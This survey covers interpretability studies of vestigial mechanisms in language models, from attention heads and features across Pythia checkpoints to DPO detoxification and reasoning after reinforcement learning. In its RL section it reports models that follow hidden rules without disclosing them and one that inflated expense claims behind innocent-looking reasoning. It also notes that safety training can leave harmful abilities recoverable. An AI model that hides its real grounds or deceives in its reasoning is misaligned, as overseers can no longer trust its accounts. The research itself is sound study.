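This evidence counts against the idea that the old copying continues but is simply outweighed. It isn't decisive, because the finished model contains other suppressing heads. A stronger test would replace all the known suppressing heads and then the copying heads. If the second replacement made the model favor the correct name more, the old copying would still be active.

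The change to a useful effect suggests another possibility, that the heads still copy names but now copy the right one.

### Stable algorithms, changing heads

The finished model does solve the task partly by copying. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, searched Pythia checkpoints for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance on a task. In the finished 160M model, the circuit for the naming task works in three stages:

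1. Induction heads detect that a name has appeared before.
2. Other heads, called S-inhibition heads, pass this information on.
3. Name-mover heads use it to attend to the other name and copy it, while copy-suppression heads lower the repeated name.

After this circuit formed, its stages remained important until the end of training. In models with 160M to 2.8B parameters, Tigges and colleagues found that the heads at each stage generally accounted for more than half of the effect measured at that stage, and the heads in the final stage for more than 70%.

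The individual heads were less stable. In the 160M model, head 6 in layer 4 began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens (near step 2,000) and suddenly stopped after about 30 billion (near step 14,000). Head 9 in layer 5 stopped acting as a successor head, which continues sequences such as numbers or weekdays, late in training, while head 0 in layer 11 showed more of this behavior.

Both heads that lost their roles are also among the five that Dahiya and Blondin found writing the repeated name most strongly at step 2,000. Head 6 in layer 4 therefore seems to have promoted the wrong name at about the time it began to act as a name mover. The head copies a name in both roles, and the main change may have been in the information that directs its attention. This comparison assumes that both teams used the same version of the Pythia model, which comes in two versions trained on slightly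 different data. Neither team tested whether one role developed into the other.

It is unclear what became of the heads that lost their roles. Pythia's weight decay is too weak to have stopped head 6 so suddenly, so other learning must have changed the head or its inputs. Tigges and colleagues suggest that self-repair, in which other heads compensate for a loss, may have kept performance stable. The old name mover might now be idle, serve as a backup, or do something useful on other kinds of text. Researchers could test these possibilities by ablating it at checkpoints after step 14,000, alone and together with the current name movers, and measuring the loss on ordinary text and on the naming task.

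### Following features across checkpoints

A single attention head can do several things, so some researchers follow smaller units called features. A feature is a direction in a network's activations that corresponds to a particular kind of input, such as plural nouns. To find features, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the activations from only a few directions at a time, drawn from a large dictionary.

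Separate dictionaries for separate checkpoints are hard to match up. A crosscoder avoids this problem by fitting one dictionary to several checkpoints at once:

activation at checkpoint t ≈ b(t) + Σ fᵢ · dᵢ(t)

Here fᵢ is the strength of feature i on a given input, and this strength is the same for every checkpoint. The vector dᵢ(t) is the feature's direction at checkpoint t, and b(t) is a constant. If the length of dᵢ(t) is close to zero, the feature is practically absent at that checkpoint.

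In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) fitted crosscoders to 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. Most features followed one of two patterns. Some were present in the random starting network, weakened sharply around step 128, recovered, and then gradually faded. Others began to form around step 1,000. Before then, the models mainly learned how often single tokens and pairs of tokens occur.

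Most features that formed during training were long-lived, remaining present at more than 60% of the checkpoints. Only 21 of the 32 checkpoints come from step 1,000 or later, so a feature that formed at step 1,000 had to last almost to the end of training to pass 60%. Even so, the feature that contributed most to a task could change. On sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", three different features were the largest contributor to the correct verb form at different points in training.

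The length of a feature's direction measures its presence but not its usefulness. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) estimated how much removing each feature would change a model's preference for the correct verb form. They call this change the indirect effect, or IE, and calculate each checkpoint's share of it:

share(c) = |IE(c)| / (|IE(c₁)| + |IE(c₂)| + |IE(c₃)|)

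The table gives four examples from Pythia-1B.

| Feature responds to | Share at 1 billion tokens | Share at 4 billion | Share at 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The word piece "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Features that detect particular word pieces tended to lose importance during training, while those that detect grammatical categories gained it. A few features, such as the one for "man", mattered early and late in training but hardly at all in between. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, features that responded to a single language were later replaced by features shared by several languages.

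The shares are limited evidence of lost function. They use absolute values, so a feature that helped the model choose the correct verb early in training and hindered it by the same amount later would have the same share at both times. They also cover only one task, and a word-piece detector that no longer affects verb agreement may still be useful elsewhere. Bayazit and colleagues point out that their results depend on the choice of checkpoints.

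### How the choice of checkpoints changes the picture

The choice of which checkpoints to include can greatly change the share of transient features found. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) fitted a crosscoder to a model's weights instead of its activations. The weights were those of the unembedding, or readout, the matrix that converts the final vector into logits. In the main dictionary for Pythia-1B, 24% of features peaked early and then decayed. In a dictionary that left out every checkpoint before step 256, the share was 0.02%.

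The two figures are consistent because a dictionary that starts at step 256 cannot include features that had already vanished by then. Together, they suggest that nearly all the early decay involved patterns from the first few hundred steps. Many of these patterns may have come from the random starting weights and never contributed to a mechanism, so the 24% is a poor estimate of how many mechanisms training builds and then drops. The figures apply only to the readout, but the same caution applies to the fading features that Ge and colleagues found, because those were also present at step 0.

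The readout also makes it harder to tell when a mechanism forms. In the Pythia models, the readout changed most between steps 512 and about 1,600, and during this period a model's internal vectors can contain information that its outputs don't yet reflect. At step 512 in Pythia-6.9B, a simple classifier could identify from these vectors almost perfectly whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, while the model's choice of verb was no better than chance. The first checkpoint in the verb-agreement table comes from about step 500, so some of the changes in the table may come from the readout rather than the features.

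The early mistake with names is harder to explain this way. The 1B model performed worst at step 1,000, when its readout was still changing quickly. But transplanting a single attention head raised the model's accuracy to 81% without changing the readout, so the readout could already produce the right preference.

### About fifty features that persist

Some early features remain important throughout training. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) trained separate sparse autoencoders at seven Pythia checkpoints, then matched features that were active on the same inputs. They found 51 features in the 160M model and 49 in the 410M model that remained stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. In the 160M model, 37 of the 51 were already present at step 1,000.

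They then removed all of these features at once from the finished model and measured the rise in loss in nats, the unit for losses computed with natural logarithms. For comparison, they did the same with two other groups of about the same size, one of similarly broad but less persistent features and one of narrow features. The brackets give 95% intervals.

| Features removed | Rise in loss, 160M | Rise in loss, 410M |
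|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 0.90 [0.51, 1.26] | 0.52 [0.48, 0.56] |
| Broad but less persistent | 0.57 [0.27, 0.90] | 0.14 [0.12, 0.17] |
| Narrow | −0.01 [−0.17, 0.12] | 0.24 [0.23, 0.26] |

The first two intervals overlap considerably at 160M, so that comparison is weak evidence that the persistent features matter more. An interval for the difference would be more informative, because both groups were tested on the same text. The 410M result is much clearer, though it is puzzling that the narrow features mattered more there than the broad but less persistent ones.

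These comparisons concern how long a feature persisted, regardless of when it formed. A feature that first appeared at step 40,000 could count as persistent if it lasted until the end, and the comparison group could include features that formed early but did not last. The experiment therefore doesn't show that early features are more important than late ones.

In the 160M model, nearly all of the effect came from 19 of the 51 features, which respond mostly to text-encoding artifacts such as fragments of Chinese characters and the symbol that replaces unreadable characters. Removing these 19 raised the loss by 0.91, with a very wide interval of 0.06 to 2.55. Removing the other 32, which respond to recognizable things such as word endings and linking words, raised it by only 0.001.

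The features kept responding to much the same inputs, but their directions in the network changed. When Stecher and colleagues reset the persistent features of the finished 160M model to their step-1,000 directions, the loss rose by 0.96, slightly more than when they removed the features. Ge and colleagues found that most feature directions turn sharply around step 1,000, so later layers in the finished model probably use the same information along a different direction. The higher loss therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the features took on a new function.

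### Induction heads that become function vector heads

Some attention heads change function. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function vector heads in 12 language models. A function vector head represents the task shared by a prompt's examples, such as giving the opposite of a word.

To measure induction, the researchers gave each model a sequence of 50 random tokens followed by the same sequence. A head's induction score is the share of its attention that goes to the token an induction head would copy. To find function vector heads, they averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task. They then inserted this average into prompts with shuffled example answers and measured how much it helped the model give the correct answer.

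Many induction heads became function vector heads during training, but no function vector heads became induction heads. In Pythia-6.9B, for example, one head's induction score rose early and then fell as its function vector score increased. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that the simpler mechanism helps the model learn the more complex one. They did not prevent induction heads from forming to see whether function vector heads still appeared, so their observations don't test this.

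The two kinds of head have largely different effects in the finished models. Ablating function vector heads greatly reduced accuracy on prompts with ten examples. In models with more than a billion weights, ablating induction heads did little more harm than ablating random heads, as long as the researchers left the top function vector heads intact. Induction heads mattered more for the other common measure of in-context learning, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens.

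Function vector heads still tend to have higher induction scores than most other heads, at about the 90th to 95th percentile in most of the models. This may be a remnant of their earlier role, but a percentile can make a weak tendency look strong. In a model with 1,024 heads, these heads would rank about 50th to 100th, and most heads show very little induction. The attention pattern may also be useful in the new role, since a head that works out a task from examples has to attend to the answers in those examples. In the small Omniglot networks, layer 2 heads similarly kept their way of finding a label after ICL had faded, because the new strategy used it too.

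A researcher could test whether the induction-like portion of a converted head's attention is a remnant or still useful by removing only that portion. If neither accuracy on the example-based tasks nor performance on repeated text fell, the portion would be a good candidate for a vestige.

### Subnetworks inside finished models

Another approach is to remove as much of a trained model as possible while preserving one behavior. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) looked for the smallest part of a language model that could predict the next token from the current token alone. They found such subnetworks in models with up to a billion weights. Some contained less than 0.2% of a model's weights, mostly in the first MLP, and removing them severely damaged the model's performance.

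Chang and Bergen found these subnetworks in fully trained models, which must represent the current token whatever their training history. The subnetworks therefore may not date from the early stage in which models learn the frequencies of token pairs. Applying the same selection of weights to a series of early checkpoints would show whether the subnetworks were already making these predictions then.

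Other subnetworks follow a rule that the whole model has stopped following. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) studied transformers that learn to turn statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front, which is "does" in "The dog that can swim does bark". A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary, "can". The training sentences fit both rules, so only test sentences on which the rules differ can show which one the model follows. The model seemed to follow something like the simple rule at first and the correct one later.

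The researchers then searched for subsets of attention heads that each followed one of the rules, and found that subnetworks for both could coexist in one model. A subnetwork for the simple rule should answer ordinary examples perfectly and get every special test sentence wrong. If removing other heads restores this behavior without retraining the remaining weights, the early mechanism may still be intact but bypassed. But the search took 10,000 optimization steps and used data chosen to favor one rule, so it could have assembled heads that never worked together during training.

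*The Heuristic Core* (2024) describes a different arrangement, in which subnetworks that generalize well and subnetworks that generalize badly share a set of attention heads. These heads form early and compute shallow features. Later heads build on their output, so the model cannot lose the early heads without also losing the mechanism that generalizes better.

Early structure can also survive a complete change of training data. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025), researchers first trained a model on strings of matching brackets and then on ordinary language. After the first stage, they identified the half of the attention heads that mattered most for brackets. The same heads remained important for language, especially for syntax, and less so for the forms of individual words. The heads thus came to serve a new task, although the researchers had deliberately arranged the change, which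 ordinary pretraining would not do. (Fine-tuning changes existing mechanisms in a similar way.)

### How many of these parts are vestigial?

The table sorts the cases by the definitions used for the drinks network. Several classifications are provisional because researchers tested the part at only one stage of training or on only one task.

| Case | Category | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that wrote the repeated name, Pythia-160M | Repurposed | They may have copied names throughout, which would make them retained for copying |
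| Similar heads, Pythia-410M and 1B | Perhaps transient in their harmful effect | The effect shrank but may not have reached zero |
| Information about repetition from the first MLP | Repurposed | The experiments replaced the MLP's whole output |
| Former name-mover and successor heads | Transient in those roles | They may now be idle, serve as backups or have other uses |
| Features present at step 0 that fade | Outside the categories | They may never have contributed to anything |
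| Early word-piece detectors | Transient for verb agreement | They may still help with other text |
| About 50 persistent features | Retained | Overall loss is a very broad measure of what they do |
| Induction heads that became function vector heads | Repurposed | Some of their old attention pattern may be unused |
| Bigram subnetworks | Retained if they formed early | Their age is unknown |
| Subnetwork for the simple question rule | Perhaps bypassed | The search may have assembled it |
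| Heuristic core | Retained | Its heads may have gained further uses |
| Heads first trained on brackets | Repurposed | The change of task was artificial |

None of the twelve cases has been shown to be vestigial, because no study has shown both that a component lost its earlier contribution and that a trace of it survives. The converted induction heads come closest, but they have gained a new function, so they would be vestigial only with respect to copying. The former name mover in layer 4 could be fully vestigial if it turned out to be idle and still carried traces of its old role.

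The lack of confirmed vestiges is only weak evidence that they are rare. Most of these studies selected parts because they affected the output, so they were unlikely to find idle ones. A search for vestiges would have to identify parts that affected the output at an early checkpoint and follow all of them to the end of training, even those that stopped affecting it.

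## What fine-tuning and reinforcement learning leave behind

A change of training objective is a good place to look for vestiges, because researchers know when the old mechanism lost its purpose. Developers usually pretrain a language model to predict text and then train it further. In fine-tuning, they continue training on a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own outputs, and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely.

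When in-context learning fades in a small network, another mechanism gradually takes over the same task. A new objective can instead make a mechanism useless from one training step to the next, before anything has replaced it. The later stage of training also tends to be short, with small weight updates. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) reports that the learning rate in fine-tuning is often ten to a thousand times lower than the pretraining average, and that at such rates weight decay barely shrinks an unused weight. If the new objective penalizes the old behavior, training only has to stop the mechanism from affecting the output, which may take much smaller changes than removing it.

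### Toxic neurons after preference training

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) investigates how GPT-2 medium, a 24-layer model, learns to avoid toxic text. The researchers trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of continuations, one toxic and one non-toxic. DPO makes the preferred continuation, here the non-toxic one, more likely relative to the other.

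An MLP's output is a sum over its neurons:

MLP(x) = Σ mᵢvᵢ, where mᵢ = σ(x · kᵢ)

Here x is the residual stream and σ is a nonlinear function. The vector kᵢ determines how strongly neuron i responds, and vᵢ is what the neuron adds to the stream. The researchers trained a classifier to recognize toxic comments from the model's internal activity, then picked the 128 neurons whose vᵢ best matched the classifier's direction. Subtracting one of these vectors from the stream lowered the average toxicity score on 1,199 prompts from 0.453 to 0.305, so these vectors affect the output.

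DPO lowered the toxicity score to 0.208 but barely changed the toxic neurons' own weights. Instead, many small changes in earlier layers added up to a shift in the residual stream, x, that made these neurons respond less. When Lee and colleagues restored the neurons' influence without retraining the model, the score rose to 0.458. The neurons therefore belong to a bypassed mechanism, still intact but cut off from the output. The researchers suspect that the changes were small and spread out because DPO also penalizes departures from the original model's predictions.

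*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), which Lee co-wrote, found that this bypass explains only a small part of the improvement. In four pre-DPO models, the researchers set the 256 most toxic neurons to their average activity after DPO and changed nothing else. This lowered toxicity in GPT-2 medium from 0.545 to 0.465, compared with 0.210 after DPO, so the toxic neurons accounted for 24% of the reduction. The share was 16.5% in Mistral-7B and about 3% or less in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

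The rest came from small shifts in activity across all the MLP neurons. Slightly more than half of the neurons moved the stream away from the toxic direction, and the others moved it closer. Yang and colleagues sorted the helpful neurons into four groups, according to whether vᵢ pointed toward toxicity and whether the neuron's activity was positive before DPO. Setting all four groups to their post-DPO activity reduced toxicity more than DPO did in two models and somewhat less in the other two. The groups exclude every neuron whose change made the model more toxic, so the comparison with DPO favors them.

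*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) found that DPO makes small changes spread over many layers and tokens. The paper's own method, which aims to erase toxic representations, made larger changes that were mostly limited to toxic words and deeper layers.

In both accounts of DPO, the original weights barely change. Lee's restoration experiment shows that the toxic neurons can still produce toxic text. It doesn't show that suppressing them caused most of the drop in toxicity, because activating a few neurons strongly enough can outweigh changes elsewhere.

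### A thin layer over an older ability

Jain and colleagues propose that fine-tuning usually adds a "wrapper", a small transformation of an existing ability's output. In one experiment, they trained a small transformer to count how often a chosen letter, nearly always "a", appears in a string. They then fine-tuned it to count "b", using strings that always contained exactly one more "b" than "a". The model could therefore use its old mechanism to count "a" and add one to get the right answer.

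The model seems to have repurposed its old counter of "a"s rather than bypassed it, using a regularity in the training strings to compute the new answer from the old count. It failed on strings without that regularity, and a simple classifier could still read the number of "a"s from its internal activity. The wrapper that turned the old count into the new answer often involved only a few neurons. A higher learning rate made the old count harder to recover.

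Another experiment comes closer to showing a bypass. Researchers trained models to write children's stories with features such as plot twists, then used three methods of fine-tuning to stop the twists. Only one method reduced the share of stories with a twist to 12%, the same as in a model that had never trained on twists. Even then, a classifier could detect from the model's internal activity whether a story involved a twist. The model could also regain the ability to write twists faster than a model without that history could learn it. Recognizing twists may still help a model follow a story, so perhaps fine-tuning bypassed only the writing of twists and left the recognition intact.

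Both Lee's and Jain's teams conclude that safety training can leave unwanted abilities in place, and that these abilities can come back.

### Vestigial reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and RL often rewards only the answer. The forum post *Vestigial reasoning in RL* proposes that models trained this way keep writing reasoning they no longer need.

The argument is easiest to follow in a simple version of the training step. Let q be the prompt, c the written reasoning and y the answer. Let A be the reward for one attempt minus the average reward for several attempts at the same prompt. The step moves the weights in the direction

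A · (∇ log p(c | q) + ∇ log p(y | q, c))

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. The same A multiplies both terms, so a rewarded answer makes the reasoning before it more likely, even if that reasoning had no influence on the answer. Once the model answers correctly whatever it writes, every attempt earns the same reward and A is zero. The step then has no effect on the reasoning, which stays as it was.

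The post's main example comes from *Do models say what they learn?*, a study that used RL to train a 7-billion-parameter chat model to judge loan applications. The reward followed a hidden rule, such as approving all Canadian applicants. The model learned to follow such rules but rarely mentioned them. According to the post, the model approved some Canadians by chance early on, and the reward strengthened whatever reasoning it had written. Meanwhile, the model learned to use nationality directly when it gave its answer, so mentioning nationality brought no extra reward.

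This account also fits the study's finding that RL tended to make the model mention an attribute more often if using it had correlated with correct answers at the start of training, and less often if using it had correlated with wrong ones. For example, if the rule is to approve people with a negative net income, a model that discusses income will normally favor a high one and so answer wrongly. It therefore earns more reward when its reasoning ignores income or plays it down.

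The post's author predicted that the trained model would give similar answers without any reasoning. Andy Arditi, who worked on the loan study, tested this by making the model start its response with the recommendation.

| Condition | Answers that followed the hidden rule |
|---|---|
| Reasoning, then recommendation | 99.5% |
| Recommendation only, original instructions | 73.6% |
| Recommendation only, instructions that did not ask for reasoning | 81.3% |

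The author concludes that the reasoning is vestigial and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format. But if guessing would be right half the time, the model kept only about 48% to 63% of its advantage over guessing, so the reasoning may still have helped. The experiment also tests only the finished model, and reasoning is vestigial only if it contributed earlier. A better test would keep the format familiar by replacing the reasoning with text written for a different application, and would repeat this at checkpoints throughout training.

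Some readers questioned how widely the idea applies. One expected a length penalty to remove most useless reasoning. The author agreed, but warned that the penalty might also teach models to pack hidden meaning into fewer words. Another asked about problems too long to solve in one pass through the network, such as a 20-line proof. The author suggested that a model might learn to do five lines' worth of work in each pass and still write out all 20 lines.

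A third commenter described a similar experiment with expense claims. RL rewarded a model for obtaining more money but penalized it for openly planning to lie. The model kept inflating its claims while writing innocent-looking reasoning, and deleting that reasoning did not stop the inflation.

### Measuring reasoning before and after RL

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, made the comparison over time that the loan experiment lacked. They cut off a model's reasoning after k tokens and recorded pₖ, the probability that the model then gave to its eventual answer. For reasoning with T tokens, the causal importance of reasoning (CIR) is

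CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(pₖ, p_T)

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the two predictions differ. CIR is close to zero if the model is as sure of its answer at the start of its reasoning as at the end.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 40 tasks. CIR fell during RL on 19 of them, and it ended below 0.1 on 18. They also trained the model to answer the same tasks without reasoning. On tasks where the reasoning ended up with little causal importance and was too vague for another model to infer the answer from it, the two kinds of training gave similar accuracy. On the other tasks, accuracy was about 18 percentage points higher when the model was trained with reasoning.

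The vestigial hypothesis predicts a fall in CIR, but a low final value could also mean that the reasoning never mattered. Tasks that ended with a low CIR tended to start with one. On eight tasks where CIR ended close to zero, it had averaged only about 0.1 before RL, so much of this reasoning was probably closer to a by-product than a vestige. Reasoning could still be useful on these tasks. When the model first trained on 64 examples of good reasoning per task, CIR on these eight rose to about 0.4 during RL, and accuracy also ended higher.

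*The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes a chess model that produces internal vectors, called latent thoughts, in place of written reasoning. Replacing these thoughts with noise barely affected how often the model chose a legal move after RL, and it had just as little effect before RL. This is a clear case of a mechanism that is unused but did not lose its function during RL. Testing the model only after RL could have wrongly suggested that RL had made the thoughts unnecessary.

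Other work supports the idea that training strengthens a direct route from the prompt to the answer. *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?* (2026) found that training a model to reason also improved the actions it chose straight from the prompt. Later checkpoints were less likely to switch actions when given reasoning that pointed to a different one.

Written reasoning can still strongly influence a model's output. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026), replacing a navigation model's reasoning with unrelated text cut its score from 72.14% to 11.84%, and reversing only the directions in its reasoning cut the score to 16.80%. However, a model that corrupted reasoning can mislead may still succeed with no reasoning at all, so testing whether it needs the reasoning requires deleting it rather than corrupting it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that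 task difficulty also affects how much a model's reasoning matters.

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found that models often settle on an answer well before they finish reasoning. Stopping them at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with almost no loss of performance. This finding is about what happens within a single response, so it doesn't show whether the later steps were ever useful in training.

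### Useless text and idle parts

Text that doesn't affect the answer may come from parts of the network that are working normally. If ablating those parts changes what the model writes, they contribute to its output, even if the text serves no purpose.

Models trained with RL often interrupt their reasoning with "Wait" or "Actually" and try another approach. *Backtracking is Decorative* reports that removing the internal signal behind these interruptions roughly halved their number without changing accuracy. In the one model that the researchers examined in detail, three of the four parts of the circuit that produces the interruptions existed before RL. RL added the fourth, a gate that combines two of the others. All four parts help produce the interruptions, which would be vestigial only if they had once improved accuracy.

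In the loan model, the attention heads that carry information from the reasoning to the answer would be a better place to look for a vestigial component than the parts that write the reasoning. Heads that had an effect early in RL but none later, while still attending to the same words, would be good candidates.

Strange text in a model's reasoning is weak evidence of either kind of disuse. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* found that R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mix random words and nonsensical phrases into their reasoning, then give a coherent answer. Some of this text may be vestigial, but a model could still be using words that make no sense to a reader.

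### Features from earlier policies

Reinforcement learning can leave traces of earlier learning even when the task stays the same. An agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, determines what it encounters. A beginner in a maze sees only the first rooms, while a better agent reaches later ones, so the training data changes as the policy improves. In *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) proposed that such changes can permanently harm an agent's performance in new situations.

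They first imitated the effect with an image classifier, which is easier to control. For the first 1,000 passes through the data, some networks trained on only part of the training set, and others trained on data with many wrong labels. The researchers gradually corrected these faults, then trained the networks for another 1,500 passes on the full, correct data. The networks eventually fit the training images almost as well as a network that had correct data throughout, but did much worse on new images.

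Igl and colleagues explain this with "legacy features", which a network learns from early data and then reuses because they are already available. If this is right, features that are fairly useful for the new data should do more harm than nearly useless ones, which the network would not keep. To test this, they trained networks on data with varying amounts of fault, then on correct data. They measured how useful the early features were by training only a new final layer on them. Features that allowed about 30% accuracy on new images did little lasting harm, while those that allowed about 60% clearly lowered the final accuracy. A general loss of the ability to learn would not easily explain this pattern.

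Legacy features do harm because the model still uses them, so they are not vestigial. They resemble retained components if their contribution is unchanged, and repurposed components if it has changed.

As a remedy, the team trained a new network to imitate the current agent, replaced the agent with it, and repeated the process throughout training. The new network learns the agent's current behavior without having passed through all the earlier policies. This improved performance on unseen levels in several video games, including one, Climber, where performance on the training levels did not improve. Imitation can improve generalization even when the data has never changed, so the result supports the explanation only indirectly. The image experiments are more direct evidence, but they did not involve an agent.

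Later research developed the idea that networks fail to overwrite early features. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) suggest in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* that overwriting these features requires the same kind of learning that replaces memorization in grokking. They focus on the effective learning rate, which for optimizers such as Adam is roughly the learning rate divided by the norm of the weights. As the weights grow, this rate falls and old features become harder to change.

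Lyle and colleagues trained image classifiers on 10%, 50% or 100% of a dataset and then on all of it. When they controlled the weight norm and raised the learning rate again for the second stage, the networks generalized equally well regardless of how much data they had first trained on. In reinforcement learning, repeatedly raising the learning rate helped in some games and made learning unstable in others, but agents improved consistently when the researchers raised it only early in training and then kept it low.

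Other researchers study loss of plasticity, a decline in a network's ability to learn from new data. Old features, unresponsive neurons and overgrown weights could all contribute to it. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) repeatedly trained language models on a cycle of eight languages and tested how efficiently a copy of each model could then learn Vietnamese. Models with 5 million and 12 million weights, not counting embeddings, got worse after the first cycle, while one with 83 million began to get worse only after the seventh. Plasticity also declined when the mixture of languages stayed constant, so abrupt changes in the data are not the only cause. The researchers measured several possible signs of the problem, including dormant units and collapsed attention heads, but found none that was decisive.

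*Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that plasticity loss in RL is greatest very early in training, when the policy is also furthest from its final form. This timing is consistent with Igl's account but doesn't confirm it. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia et al., 2026) found that the randomness of an agent's actions also has a significant effect, and noted that the causes of plasticity loss are still unclear.

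## When history is the best explanation of a component

Some parts of a trained network seem to do nothing useful, perhaps because they were useful only earlier in training. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Neel Nanda, who worked out how a small network adds by rotation, described "weird vestigial organs" that help early in training and remain after a later algorithm has replaced them. Nanda knew of no concrete example but would have been very surprised if there were none.

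A researcher who thinks they have found one needs to support four premises about the component:

1. Past use: it once made a particular contribution.
2. Lost use: it no longer makes that contribution.
3. Idleness: it makes no other contribution now.
4. Dependence: it would be absent or different if training had skipped the stage in which it was useful.

Past use, lost use and idleness describe a component that was once useful and no longer is. They don't explain why it is there, because it might have existed before it was useful and stayed anyway, and only dependence links its presence to its past.

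If the component is not idle, the argument may still apply to one of its properties. For example, a head with a new use could keep an old attention pattern that is unnecessary for the new use. The researcher would then have to show that the pattern itself is idle.

### Is it still the same component?

To establish past use or lost use, a researcher compares a component at two checkpoints, assuming it is the same component at both. But a label like "head 9 in layer 8" only identifies a position in the network. Dahiya and Blondin chose that head in Pythia-160M because it did the most to suppress the repeated name at the end of training, then followed it backward. At step 2,000, the head in that position did almost none of this work. This method also misses heads that mattered early and then faded. To find those, a researcher has to choose heads at an early checkpoint and follow them forward.

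Requiring a component to keep the same weights or the same direction in the residual stream would be too strict. Under strong weight decay, a component lasts only if training keeps rebuilding it, and the directions of Pythia's persistent features rotated during training.

A better approach is to track the property that the historical explanation is meant to explain. If a head is said to attend to the previous token because doing so once helped the model copy, that attention pattern has to persist from the useful period to the end of training. To check that the late pattern comes from the early one, an experimenter can scramble the pattern soon after it stops being useful and let training continue. If the pattern returns, the head did not need to inherit it from the earlier period.

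A lost contribution may also come back. Singh and colleagues added MLPs to their two-layer Omniglot network and trained it on 12,800 characters with only five drawings each. In-context learning (ICL) appeared, faded and appeared again. We can therefore say that a component of a finished network had lost its use by the time training stopped, but we can't predict from this whether further training would restore it.

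### Showing that a part is idle

It is hard to show that a component is idle, because this means showing that it never does anything. It may act only on rare inputs, as the head that handled lists with two Adas did, or only when another component fails, as the backup head H₂ did.

The answer also depends on which metric is used. When Nanda and colleagues removed the connection that carries information around the MLP, accuracy did not change, but the loss rose from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 9.1 × 10⁻⁷. They reasonably ignored this connection when they described how the network adds. But training responds to the loss, so it can preserve a component whose benefit is too small to matter to any user.

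Redundancy makes single ablations misleading. The Omniglot network has a direct path from input to output that bypasses the attention heads. On the CIWL evaluator, this path alone picks the correct label out of two 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Removing it from the intact network lowers accuracy only from 98.7% to 96.7%, because the heads already produce nearly all the same answers.

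Testing every combination of parts is impractical. Pythia-160M has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. But a researcher studying one head needs to test only the 143 pairs that include it, and can shorten this list by ablating the head and noting which other heads change their output, since those are the likely backups.

Ablation can also make a property look useful when it isn't. In the modular addition network, when one of the four heads attends more to the first number, another attends less to it by almost the same amount. Both heads write nearly the same information, so these changes in attention cancel, and together the heads add an amplified copy of the inputs to the residual stream. Ablating one head would leave the other's changes uncancelled, and any resulting damage might suggest that the changes had been useful. A fairer test would be to make both heads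 attend evenly at the same time.

Nanda and colleagues suspect that these heads exist because weight decay keeps the embeddings small. That would explain the amplification but not the swings in attention, since uniform attention would amplify the inputs just as well. The swings are probably not a vestige, because weight decay this strong should have erased an unused pattern long before training ended. A small difference between what the two heads write may be maintaining them.

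An intervention can also put the network into a state that ordinary inputs never produce. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, recount a dispute in which other researchers warned that some interventions activate dormant pathways. The experimenter may then conclude that the network relies on a part that it doesn't use when intact. This mistake would be especially easy to make with a vestige that still works when activated. Dahiya and Blondin guarded against a related problem by inserting a head's average output over many names in both orders, since its output from a single other prompt might have introduced a competing name. They computed this average from names and sentences that did not appear in the test.

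A part that is absent from a published circuit isn't necessarily idle. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible subnetwork by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. A connection left out of one of these circuits may be essential to another.

Researchers can still test whether a part is idle. They can report that removing it, both alone and together with its likely backups, changes the loss by less than a stated amount on stated inputs. These inputs should include the kinds on which the part used to matter. But even a tiny benefit can maintain a part under AdamW, so ruling out such a benefit may require further training.

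### Changing the training run

If a component depends on an early stage of training, it would not have formed in a run without that stage. The final weights cannot show whether this is true, since two networks with identical weights can have different histories. Checkpoints from the original run show the order in which mechanisms appeared, but not whether the later ones required the earlier ones.

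Dahiya and Blondin acknowledge that their results don't establish why copying develops before suppression of the repeated name. Suppression may become useful only after copying has made that name a strong candidate, or the training data may cause copying to develop first. They say that telling the two apart would require different data or an intervention during training.

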